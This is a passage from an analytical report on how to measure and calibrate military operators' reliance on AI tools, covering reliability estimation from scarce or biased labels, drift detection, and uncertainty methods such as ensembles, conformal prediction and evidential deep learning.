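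Guo and colleagues can include such costs in the payoffs. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, which is below 1 when the operator has a reason to avoid manual work. For example, using a tool that is right 75% of the time is over-trust for an operator who is right 85% of the time. If the operator has a second urgent job and γ is 0.8, the adjusted figure for manual work is 68%, so using the tool is no longer over-trust. This is a practical way to allow for workload, but a single coefficient cannot represent different costs for different labels.

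Somebody also has to choose the thresholds that define misplaced reliance. NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds to their systems, so one ally could consider it sensible to accept a recommendation when another would consider it over-reliance.

### Being right by luck

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes at all. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so judging by outcomes makes following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which following the AI is appropriate whenever one should expect it to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person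 should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

Okamura and Yamada's definition judges reliance by its expected outcome. A detector running during operations has little alternative, since operators may not learn what a radar contact was until hours later, if ever. But the result then depends on what information is used to form the expectation. Patriot's excellent record against ballistic missiles was poor evidence that a symbol for an anti-radiation missile was real when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. A detector that used only the system's general record could have classified the decision to fire on the Tornado as appropriate reliance.

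Luck averages out over many cases, so outcome measures remain useful for exercises, but small samples are risky. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an operator who sees ten outputs, seven of them right, and accepts seven at random. The operator will still make more correct decisions than the tool alone 18.3% of the time.

Even perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, and they decide for themselves when it is wrong. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Their reliance is equally good, but Blake needs training or a better tool.

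### Disputes over measurement

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments measured only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used measures like those of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Someone who starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one shows "appropriate reliance" under the first approach, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

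Formulas with the same name can also differ. The review's formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance divide the errors by all cases of initial disagreement. If A had initially disagreed with the tool every time, both of A's rates would be 16%, which makes A look balanced. Dividing over-reliance errors by the number of wrong outputs gives 80%, and dividing under-reliance errors by the number of right outputs gives 20%, which makes A look far too trusting. The first pair of rates describes how often each error happens, and the second describes how A responds when the tool is wrong or right. A program that issues a warning when over-reliance exceeds 50% would warn A only if it used the second formula.

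Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and that few examined how reliance changes over time. Both gaps matter here because military operators are trained and a detector is meant to pick up changes in reliance.

Questionnaires are a poor solution to these problems. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425). Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea whether their trust matched the system's performance. Rehman acknowledges that this measures only how well calibrated people believe they are, and that checking their answers would require independent evidence of how the system performs. An operator who badly over-trusts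 a tool could sincerely give their own calibration the highest rating.

Benk and Sokol (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that trust calibration makes sense only if there is a correct answer, the standard for judging the tool stays fixed, and the goals and options are known. They say Guo and colleagues' framework works only because it assumes the decision problem is already settled. In their example, a hiker asks an AI which of two paths is shorter, gets the right answer, and is injured in a storm because that path has no shelter. The hiker was justified in trusting the answer but had asked the wrong question.

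This is less of a problem for tasks such as identifying vehicles or radar contacts, which have correct answers even if nobody learns them in time. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. The problem matters more higher up the chain of command. A chatbot could be right or wrong about whether the Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, but the decision whether to put armed personnel aboard also depended on how China might respond and what risks the United States would accept, so knowing how accurate the chatbot was could not have settled it.

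## Estimating a tool's reliability from few or poor data

Even when a task has a correct answer, such as identifying a vehicle, a program that monitors an operator needs an estimate of how often the tool gets it right. Okamura and Yamada knew this probability, P_auto, because they had programmed it into their drone simulator. In a real operation, someone has to estimate it from past results. Coalitions often lack a defined baseline of performance, and Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that nobody can calibrate operators' reliance without one.

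### Four problems in a coalition

Tomsett and colleagues list four conditions that weaken AI tools in coalition operations. Each also makes it harder to estimate how weak the tools have become.

One problem is a shortage of labelled data. Sensors may collect thousands of images, but staff rarely have time to clean them and record the correct answer for each. Without those answers, staff cannot use the images to measure the tool's accuracy. Data may also be hard to reach. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data decision support tools need exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

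Conditions also change during an operation. When US European Command began using Maven to help Ukraine in February 2022, the tool's AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, as the journalist Katrina Manson explains in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. This helped, but it also meant that earlier results, even those from Ukraine, came from a version no longer in use. In Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, its detections had been wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). An operator in 2022 would therefore have learned very little from a single accuracy figure for Maven.

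An adversary can deliberately make a tool fail. Russia has painted some of its trucks with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the computer vision in Ukrainian drones (Newdick, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, 2026). The paint makes the trucks unlike the images used to train the classifier, says Todd Humphreys in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Retraining takes thousands of new images, after which the Russians can change the pattern. How well the paint works depends on the sensors, the algorithms and whether the drone also has a thermal camera, according to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026). An enemy looks for the cases a tool gets wrong and produces more of them, so the tool's past average overstates its accuracy. An enemy could also save a trick for an important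 attack, which makes a long run of good results less reassuring.

Finally, weak networks change which tools an analyst can reach. If an ally's classifier drops off the network and another replaces it, the first one's record is little help in estimating the second's reliability. A broken connection can also keep correct answers from reaching the device that stores the record. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to expect poor or no connectivity in most future operations.

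### What 20 trials can show

Suppose staff test an ally's classifier on 20 images from the current operation, and it labels 18 correctly. Its estimated accuracy is 90%, but a tool that is right only 75% of the time would do at least this well in about one test in 11.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to express this doubt. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible accuracy was before the test. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s correct answers in n trials, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

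accuracy ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

If a tool is correct in 18 of 20 cases, a uniform prior gives a Beta(19, 3) posterior for its accuracy. The mean is 0.86, and there is a 95% chance that the accuracy is between about 0.70 and 0.97. If the operator is right 80% of the time, the chance that the tool is worse than the operator is about 0.18. The tool is probably better, but a detector that treated it as better would be wrong in nearly one in five such cases.

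*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Beta method, among others, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The more common method relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. For 18 correct answers out of 20, it gives a range of 77% to 103%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the tool gets all 20 right, it gives 100% with no margin of error, whereas the Beta method gives a range of about 84% to nearly 100%. In the paper's simulations, the common method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

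Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the 20 images are five photographs each of four trucks, and the tool gets either all or none of each truck's photographs right, the test has only four independent trials.

More trials narrow the range, but slowly. Suppose staff want to tell a tool that is 85% accurate from an operator who is 80% accurate. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding the real one. The standard formula gives the number of labelled cases for each:

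n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900

If the tool and the operator label the same images, staff need the correct answers for only one set of 900 images, and for fewer if the two tend to miss the same ones. Larger gaps are much easier to detect. Detecting a drop from 90% to 60%, like that of the classifier whose drone flew from desert to forest, takes only about 30 cases before the drop and 30 after. Monitoring in the field may therefore reveal that a tool's performance has collapsed, but will seldom reveal that a tool is slightly better or worse than its operator.

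Recent military tests are small by this standard. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine language models on military decisions, has 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. If graders marked each answer right or wrong, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Adding questions means spending more or accepting worse ones. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), which describes a language model for military use, sorts its tests into three groups by how much work experts put into them. In the best group, experts write every question and answer without AI. Tests that AI helps write and experts check cost substantially less, but may keep some of the AI's bias. Military experts have not reviewed the third group.

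*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says that testers can need more data than they could feasibly collect, which leaves uncommon situations untested. The tests also don't resemble military work. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* says that the Pentagon has no active collection of tests for military tasks, and that most AI tests use clean data and unambiguous questions. A thousand such questions would give a precise estimate of how well a tool answers them without showing how reliable it is in operations.

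### When answers are wrong, late or missing

The "correct" answers can themselves be wrong. Suppose a tool sorts vehicles into military and civilian and is right 90% of the time, but one reference label in ten is wrong, and these errors are independent of the tool's. The tool will match the reference label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose a tool appears to be right 82% of the time, but 10% of the labels used to test it are wrong. Staff who know the labels' error rate can calculate the tool's true accuracy: (0.82 − 0.1) / (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.9, or 90%. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports that studies put the label error rate in real-world datasets at roughly 5%, but hurried labelling in wartime could easily be worse.

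The correction fails if the labeller and the tool make the same mistakes. For example, the same camouflage may fool both. If the labels are wrong on exactly the images the tool gets wrong, a tool that is right 90% of the time will appear perfect.

Correct answers may also arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that handled 300 cases a day while its performance gradually fell. When correct answers arrived immediately, an alarm sounded soon after the decline began. With a week's delay the alarm lagged behind, and with delays of months or years it never sounded during the simulation. Monitors that needed no correct answers gave no reliable signal, even as precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

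Evaluators can also estimate accuracy without correct answers by using the confidence the tool states for each output. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that stated confidence can stop matching accuracy when conditions change, and that this method then typically overestimates performance. The method is therefore least dependable in the situations where a detector relies on it most.

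Staff never learn whether some labels were right, and the labels they can check may be a biased sample. In the earlier example, operator B accepted 80 of a tool's 100 labels, and 78 of those were right. If staff follow up only the labels B acted on, the tool appears to be right 97.5% of the time, when its real accuracy is 80%. If they follow up only the 20 labels B rejected, of which two were right, it appears to be right 10% of the time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) analyses systems of this second kind, which yield feedback only on cases sent to an expert and none on accepted AI answers.

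Medical researchers call this verification bias and have studied it since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect of having a disease. In the military case, the bias gets worse as the operator gets better at spotting errors. Of the 80 labels Operator A accepted, 64 were right, which gives the true figure of 80% because A accepted right and wrong labels at the same rate. A detector that used the 97.5% figure would mistake Operator B's excellent rejections for under-trust.

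If staff know only that 78 of the 80 accepted labels were right, they can conclude that between 78 and 98 of all 100 were right, depending on the 20 nobody checked. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the risk of severe losses, and ranks further checks by how much uncertainty each removes relative to its cost. For B's tool, the useful checks are of rejected labels, ideally a random sample. But a commander may be reluctant to send a drone to look at a vehicle that an analyst has already dismissed.

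When the outcome can never be known, experts can guess it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment prevents doctors from observing whether they would have recovered. A panel of analysts could do the same for contacts that nobody followed up, though their guesses would bring back the problem of wrong labels. Finding time for this may be a bigger problem. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, while the ability to cross-check those targets was eroding.

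### Getting more from the data

Staff can add data from similar missions. Suppose the classifier got 18 of 20 images right in the present operation and 70 of 100 right in an earlier one. Ignoring the earlier results gives an estimated accuracy of 86%, as before. Counting them in full gives 73%, and counting each as a fifth of a new result gives 79%. The operator is right 80% of the time, so whether the tool appears better or worse than the operator depends on the weight given to the earlier results.

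Hierarchical models choose the weight more systematically. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) explains how they work in drug trials. The model pulls each trial's estimate towards the average of all the trials, which prevents researchers from reading too much into one extreme result. How far it pulls depends on how much the trials are assumed to differ. Two or three missions show little about how much missions differ, so the estimate still depends heavily on an assumption. *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) acknowledges the same problem with expensive electrical components, for which the choice of prior largely determines the result when there are few tests.

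The opposite approach is to estimate accuracy separately for each condition. This avoids averaging high accuracy by day with low accuracy at night, but leaves fewer data for each estimate. If the 20 images divide equally among the four combinations of day or night and desert or forest, each combination has only five. Even if the tool gets all five right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 54% to nearly 100%.

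Staff also cannot safely estimate performance in untested conditions by assuming that it changes smoothly from one condition to the next. A testing guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) warns that small changes in input can cause sudden large changes in a machine learning model's output. Methods that interpolate between tested conditions therefore tend to overestimate how predictable the model is. For example, good results at noon and at midnight do not guarantee good results at dusk. The guidebook recommends separate tests in which people search for failures. These tests can reveal that a tool fails on striped trucks, but not how often an operator will encounter one, so their results do not belong in the average.

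Discounting old data helps when the tool or its surroundings change gradually. For example, a program could halve the weight of each result after every 50 new cases. But the weights would then never total more than about 73 cases, however long the tool stayed in service. An estimate of 85% would always have a margin of about eight points either way, even if nothing had changed.

Deciding when to discount old test results is difficult because a tool can change without an update. Richard and colleagues describe an AI agent that maintains a picture of nearby shipping and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent also passes on its own inferences without labelling them, and these affect what it does later. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. They propose defining conditions under which test evidence expires. This is more honest than relying on an old score,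 but once the evidence expires, the detector has no baseline until somebody runs another test.

Staff could use a drift alarm, which monitors incoming data for changes, to decide when to retest a tool. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five kinds on census data over 30 simulated days. At 50 cases a day, a widely used alarm called the Population Stability Index went off on all 30 days with no real change in the data. It became dependable only above about 200 cases a day. Another, Maximum Mean Discrepancy, rarely gave a false alarm but almost never detected a real change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, averaging less than one false alarm in 30 days and detecting up to 90% of days with a large shift. But Singh changed only one feature, people's ages, and images of a battlefield can change in many more ways. These alarms also detect changes in the data, which may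 not make the tool less accurate.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents an alarm that detects when a tool's stated probabilities stop matching outcomes, while limiting the rate of false alarms. It caught 96.2% of partial shifts, but after an average delay of 1,919 cases. A small unit might not see that many cases in a whole deployment, and the alarm can miss a brief change, such as a deception that lasts one afternoon.

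### The operator's own accuracy

The comparison with the operator has so far assumed that the operator is right exactly 80% of the time, but this figure must also be estimated from the same shortage of data. If the operator gets 16 of 20 test images right, the Beta method gives a mean of 77% and a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. If a tool gets 18 of 20 right in a separate test, the operator's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 percentage points below the tool's to 13 points above it.

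The test must also use the operator's unaided decisions, the baseline that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls for, but normal work with the tool rarely records them. Operator B made 96% of final decisions correctly with the tool's help, and was right in 18 of the 20 cases (90%) where B overruled it. Neither figure shows how accurate B would be alone on all 100 images. A unit could measure this by hiding the tool's label on a random sample of images, but that takes extra time and, if the tool is better than the operator, means accepting more mistakes.

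A unit could instead use the average for all its analysts, which is quicker to measure but can mislead. If half the analysts are right 70% of the time and half are right 90% of the time, the average is 80%. A detector that compared that average with a tool's 85% would encourage every analyst to use the tool, including those who do better without it.

Operators' accuracy also changes. An analyst who scored 80% in a quiet classroom may do much worse at the end of a night shift. If bad weather affects the analyst and the tool equally, the tool's lower score is no reason to rely on it less. Alarms that monitor only the incoming images would not detect that the analyst is tired.

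*Careful Judge* (2026), a method for dividing decisions between an AI and a human, assumes that the human's labels are correct, which is reasonable if the human is an expert with plenty of time. But if the operator being assessed supplies the labels, the operator will score 100% and the tool's score will measure only how often the two agree.

### When to withhold judgement

A cautious detector can assess an operator's reliance on a tool only when the whole 95% interval for the tool's accuracy is above or below the operator's own accuracy. If the tool has answered 18 of 20 cases correctly, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. An operator's accuracy of 80% falls inside that range, so the detector gives no result.

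This prevents many mistaken prompts, but it leaves operators without help when the tool is new to them. If the operator is known to be right 80% of the time and the tool is right 90% of the time, the detector needs about 60 labelled cases to have an even chance of reaching a judgement. If the tool is instead right 85% of the time, the detector still needs about 250 cases, even with the operator's accuracy known. Uncertainty about the operator's accuracy raises both numbers.

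The rule is also stricter than it looks, because the whole interval lies on one side of the operator's accuracy only when the probability that the tool is better, or that it is worse, reaches about 97.5%. By the same reasoning as the earlier threshold for accepting an output, this makes sense only if a mistaken prompt does 39 times as much harm as a missing one (39/40 = 0.975). That ratio may be right for a prompt that interrupts a crew with a minute to decide, but it is hard to defend for a short message to an analyst who can easily check another image. If a mistaken prompt is only four times as harmful, a probability of 80% is enough, and the 82% chance that the tool is better than the operator would just justify encouraging its use.

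Some statisticians assume the lowest reliability that the evidence allows. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops such a method that also works when test results depend on one another. This pessimism is sensible when deciding whether software is safe enough to use at all, but in a detector it would make sound reliance look like over-trust and hide real under-trust. If the detector took 70% as the accuracy of the tool that got 18 of 20 right, it would warn an operator who is right 80% of the time against relying on a tool that is probably better.

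## Getting a tool to report its own uncertainty

Even a careful estimate of a tool's accuracy is an average over many outputs, but the operator has to accept or reject them one at a time. A tool that is right 80% of the time may be almost certain to be right about one truck and little better than a guess about the next. A reliable estimate of uncertainty for each output would let the program monitoring the operator treat the two cases differently.

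### A blurred truck and an unknown one

Suppose a classifier sorts vehicles into trucks, missile launchers and tanks, and receives two images. One shows a blurred shape that could be a truck or a launcher, both common in the training data. The other is a sharp picture of a vehicle the enemy has just brought into service.

The uncertainty about the blurred image is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance or ambiguity in the thing observed. More training data would not settle which vehicle it is, though a second photograph might. The uncertainty about the new vehicle is epistemic, meaning it comes from gaps in what the tool has learned. Developers could reduce it by retraining the tool on labelled images of that vehicle.

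An operator should respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. When an image is blurred, a person may do no better than the tool, so the sensible step is to get another image. When a vehicle is new to the tool, an analyst who has read a recent intelligence report may recognise it at once, and in that case should overrule the tool. Tomsett and colleagues consider epistemic uncertainty particularly important in coalitions, because partners bring tools trained on data from earlier operations.

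### Why ordinary probabilities mislead

Most classifiers already produce a probability for each label. The network computes a score f for every class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

Scores of 4 for truck, 2 for launcher and 0 for tank become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the classes in the training data, which leaves no probability for "none of these". A new kind of vehicle often gets a high probability for one of the classes, although it could in principle get 33% for each.

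*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines a very common type of network that divides all possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the scores change linearly with the input. The outermost regions extend forever, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing as an input moves further from the training data, and the network's reported confidence grows with it. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%.

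The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not strictly cover images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues also ran experiments on images. They trained a network to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new images of the same kinds, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise.

They then retrained the network to give low confidence on noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise, the minimum possible with ten classes, and to 26% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on photographs of other everyday objects. This is discouraging for military use, since a new enemy truck looks much more like a known truck than like noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class and proves that the network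 will choose it for inputs far enough from the training data. The proof does not cover new inputs that resemble the training data.

### Methods and what they cost

Temperature scaling is the correction that takes the least extra computing, almost none. It divides every score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that best matches the probabilities to the tool's accuracy on a set of labelled images. With T = 2, the probabilities in the example become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) reports that temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.8 to 2.2 percentage points in tests on handwritten digits. But the same T applies to every image, so it does little to identify the images the tool is likely to get wrong.

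An ensemble does more. Developers train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree:

epistemic uncertainty = H(average of the probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities)

H is entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. If two networks both give truck and launcher 50% each, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero, so the image is simply ambiguous. If one network gives truck 100% and the other gives launcher 100%, the average is still 50% each, but neither network has any entropy of its own. The whole bit is then epistemic. Researchers dispute whether such a subtraction really separates the two kinds of uncertainty, as Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) note in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*

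Ensembles strain the storage and processing power of small devices. Lamaakal and colleagues ran an image classifier on a microcontroller, where it used 280 kilobytes of storage and took 95 milliseconds per image. An ensemble used 680 kilobytes and took 125 milliseconds, and it did not fit on a smaller chip. A drone's computer is usually far more powerful than these chips, but it also runs larger networks.

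Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. If developers leave it on when the tool is in use, the same image gives slightly different results each time, and the spread indicates uncertainty. One network needs less storage than an ensemble, but ten runs take about ten times as long as one. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), developers can add the method to a finished network, but it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds that the method's estimates are less well calibrated than an ensemble's and depend heavily on the share of units switched off.

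Another option is to train a second network to predict whether the first is right. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, then tested the result with human partners. Their second network takes the features that the classifier has extracted from an image and learns to output 1 when the classifier's label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. It separated right labels from wrong ones much better than softmax probabilities did, with little extra computation. However, it has to learn from the classifier's mistakes, and an accurate classifier makes few.

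Lamaakal and colleagues also add small networks to the classifier, but each one predicts the activity in one layer from the activity in the layer before. A large prediction error suggests an unfamiliar input. The method fitted on both chips. On a stream of digits that included corrupted images, it detected the drop in accuracy after a median of 24 images, compared with 35 for an ensemble and 42 for ordinary confidence. However, it needs access to the classifier's inner layers, which an ally may not want to share.

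Conformal prediction needs only the tool's probabilities. It replaces the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose staff have 99 labelled images and want the set to include the right label at least 90% of the time. They record the probability the tool gave each image's correct label, rank these from highest to lowest, and use the 90th as a cut-off. If the cut-off is 15%, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A clear image of a truck might get one label, while the blurred image might get two. The extra computing is negligible, and *TCUQ* (2025) adapts the approach to microcontrollers.

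The guarantee is an average, so the sets could be right 99% of the time by day and 81% by night. It also averages over all the labelled samples staff could have collected, so with only 20 images there is about a 7% chance that the true rate is below 80%.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning aims to measure epistemic uncertainty with one network and one run, which makes it attractive for small devices. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced it in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence, e, for each of K classes. The evidence is zero or more and has no upper limit. Formulas from subjective logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain opinions, then give:

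- Total: S = (e_1 + 1) + (e_2 + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)
- Belief in class k: b_k = e_k / S
- Uncertainty: u = K / S
- Probability of class k: p_k = (e_k + 1) / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. Suppose the network's evidence for an image is 8 for truck, 1 for launcher and 0 for tank. Adding one to each gives 9, 2 and 1, for a total of 12. Dividing the evidence by 12 gives beliefs of 0.67, 0.08 and 0, and dividing the number of classes, 3, by 12 gives an uncertainty of 0.25. The table compares this image with the blurred one and the new vehicle, using invented evidence for each.

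| Image | Evidence | Total (S) | Beliefs | Uncertainty (u) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly clear truck | 8, 1, 0 | 12 | 0.67, 0.08, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Blurred truck or launcher | 20, 19, 0 | 42 | 0.48, 0.45, 0 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| New vehicle | 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The highest probability is 50% for both the blurred image and the new vehicle, so probability alone cannot distinguish them. The uncertainty, u, can distinguish them because the network has plenty of conflicting evidence about the blurred image and almost no evidence about the new vehicle. The label for the blurred image has a 50% chance of being wrong even though u is only 0.07, so u does not measure the chance of error.

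Sensoy and colleagues showed the benefit of an evidential network by rotating an image of the digit 1. As the image turned, an ordinary network labelled it 2 and then 5, each time with high probability, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also trained networks on five kinds of object and tested them on five others, which resembles showing a military classifier a new type of enemy vehicle. The evidential network's outputs were more uncertain than those from an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout.

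### What its critics found

These results show that u tends to rise on unfamiliar images, but not that its value correctly measures how much the network has yet to learn. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the training method cannot teach the network to measure this correctly. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10, the best estimate of its probability of heads is 70%, but that estimate should be much less certain than after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove that in both cases the network scores best on the basic training objective by putting all its weight on exactly 70%. The objective averages the penalty over all the probabilities the network gives weight to, and with the usual penalties that average is never lower than the penalty for their mean. Spreading the weight to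 express doubt therefore never improves the network's score, and usually worsens it.

Developers counter overconfidence by adding a term that penalises it, as Sensoy and colleagues did. Jürgens and colleagues prove that common terms of this kind set a budget for total uncertainty across the training data. The size of this budget depends on the weight the developer gives the term and need not depend on the amount of data. They also trained an ordinary network 100 times, each time on a fresh sample from a known process, and measured how much its predictions varied. A faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty should match that variation. The evidential networks' estimates differed substantially from it, especially where there were no training data, and changing the term's weight did not fix this.

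Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the numbers are meaningless as quantities but that their order can still be useful. An image with u = 0.75 is more likely to be unfamiliar than one with u = 0.07. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, likewise see the method as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The method also has a practical flaw. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the network stops learning from training examples for which it produces no evidence, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

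The fullest defence comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They derive the method from a generalised form of Bayesian statistics and argue that u measures "distributional uncertainty", the doubt about the class probabilities that remains if the network's settings are taken as correct. They accept that u does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. They give the number a clearer meaning but concede the critics' main point, since doubt about the network's settings is what more data should reduce. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the partly improvised training objective with a derived one. Other papers accept the limitation. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), for example, uses the method as a rule of thumb.

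### What fails when conditions change

Temperature scaling matches confidence to accuracy only on data like the images developers used to choose T. Lamaakal and colleagues say such corrections generally fail when conditions shift. Hein and colleagues show that no fixed T can solve the problem far from the training data, because the gap between scores eventually becomes too large for T to offset.

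Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee when snow arrives or the enemy repaints its trucks, because the guarantee requires that the new images and the labelled ones could have come from the same source in any order. For a new type of vehicle, the prediction set can never contain the right label, because that label is not on the tool's list.

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout offer no such guarantee, and they can fail in the same conditions. If every network in an ensemble has learned to recognise trucks by their camouflage, they may all mistake a launcher in truck colours for a truck. A second network that predicts whether the first is correct has also learned from the old conditions. Warmsley and colleagues chose theirs partly for its potential on unfamiliar data, but they tested it on images from a standard collection with the same ten classes.

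Getting a tool to report its uncertainty is even harder when someone is deliberately trying to deceive it. When Hein and colleagues altered test images to deceive their ordinary network, its average confidence rounded to 100%. Retraining the network on noise lowered this only to 63%.

A coalition also cannot simply pick the method with the best published score. Hein et al. and Lamaakal et al. both trained networks on handwritten digits and tested whether the networks' ordinary confidence could distinguish digits from pictures of clothing. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, Hein's network scored 0.97. Lamaakal's scored 0.07, which means it was usually more confident about the clothing than the digits. The difference is so large that one figure may be a mistake. If both are right, the result depends heavily on the network.

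### Language models

Chatbots such as the one that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo present a different problem, because a language model has no fixed list of answers. Its developer can read the probability the model assigns to each word, but that probability partly measures how predictable the wording is. For example, "The ship is carrying centrifuges" and "There are centrifuges aboard" mean the same thing, so the probability of that answer is split between them.

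An operator can ask the model how confident it is. The reply is more text from the same process that produced the answer, so "90% confident" is informative only if staff have checked how often answers given with that confidence are right on questions like the ones they now face. A model that is right nine times in ten when it states 90% confidence about geography may be right much less often when it states the same confidence about shipping manifests.

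The other approach is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. This can expose invented details, which may change from one attempt to the next, but not an error that every attempt shares. If the chatbot relied on the same misleading report about the ship each time, all the answers could agree and be wrong. Removing one source at a time and asking again would be a better test because it would show whether the conclusion depended on a single report. Agreement also depends on how much randomness the software allows, and with very little, the answers will match whether or not they are true. Ten attempts take about ten times as much computing as one, which matters on a small device or a slow network.

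There is little evidence on how such estimates work for intelligence staff. *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a study plan from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, says it remains unclear how analysts use uncertainty information from these models.

### What a detector can safely use

A detector should not use any of these scores as the probability of error until staff have checked them against correct answers. It can use the scores to sort outputs into groups and then estimate the tool's accuracy in each group.

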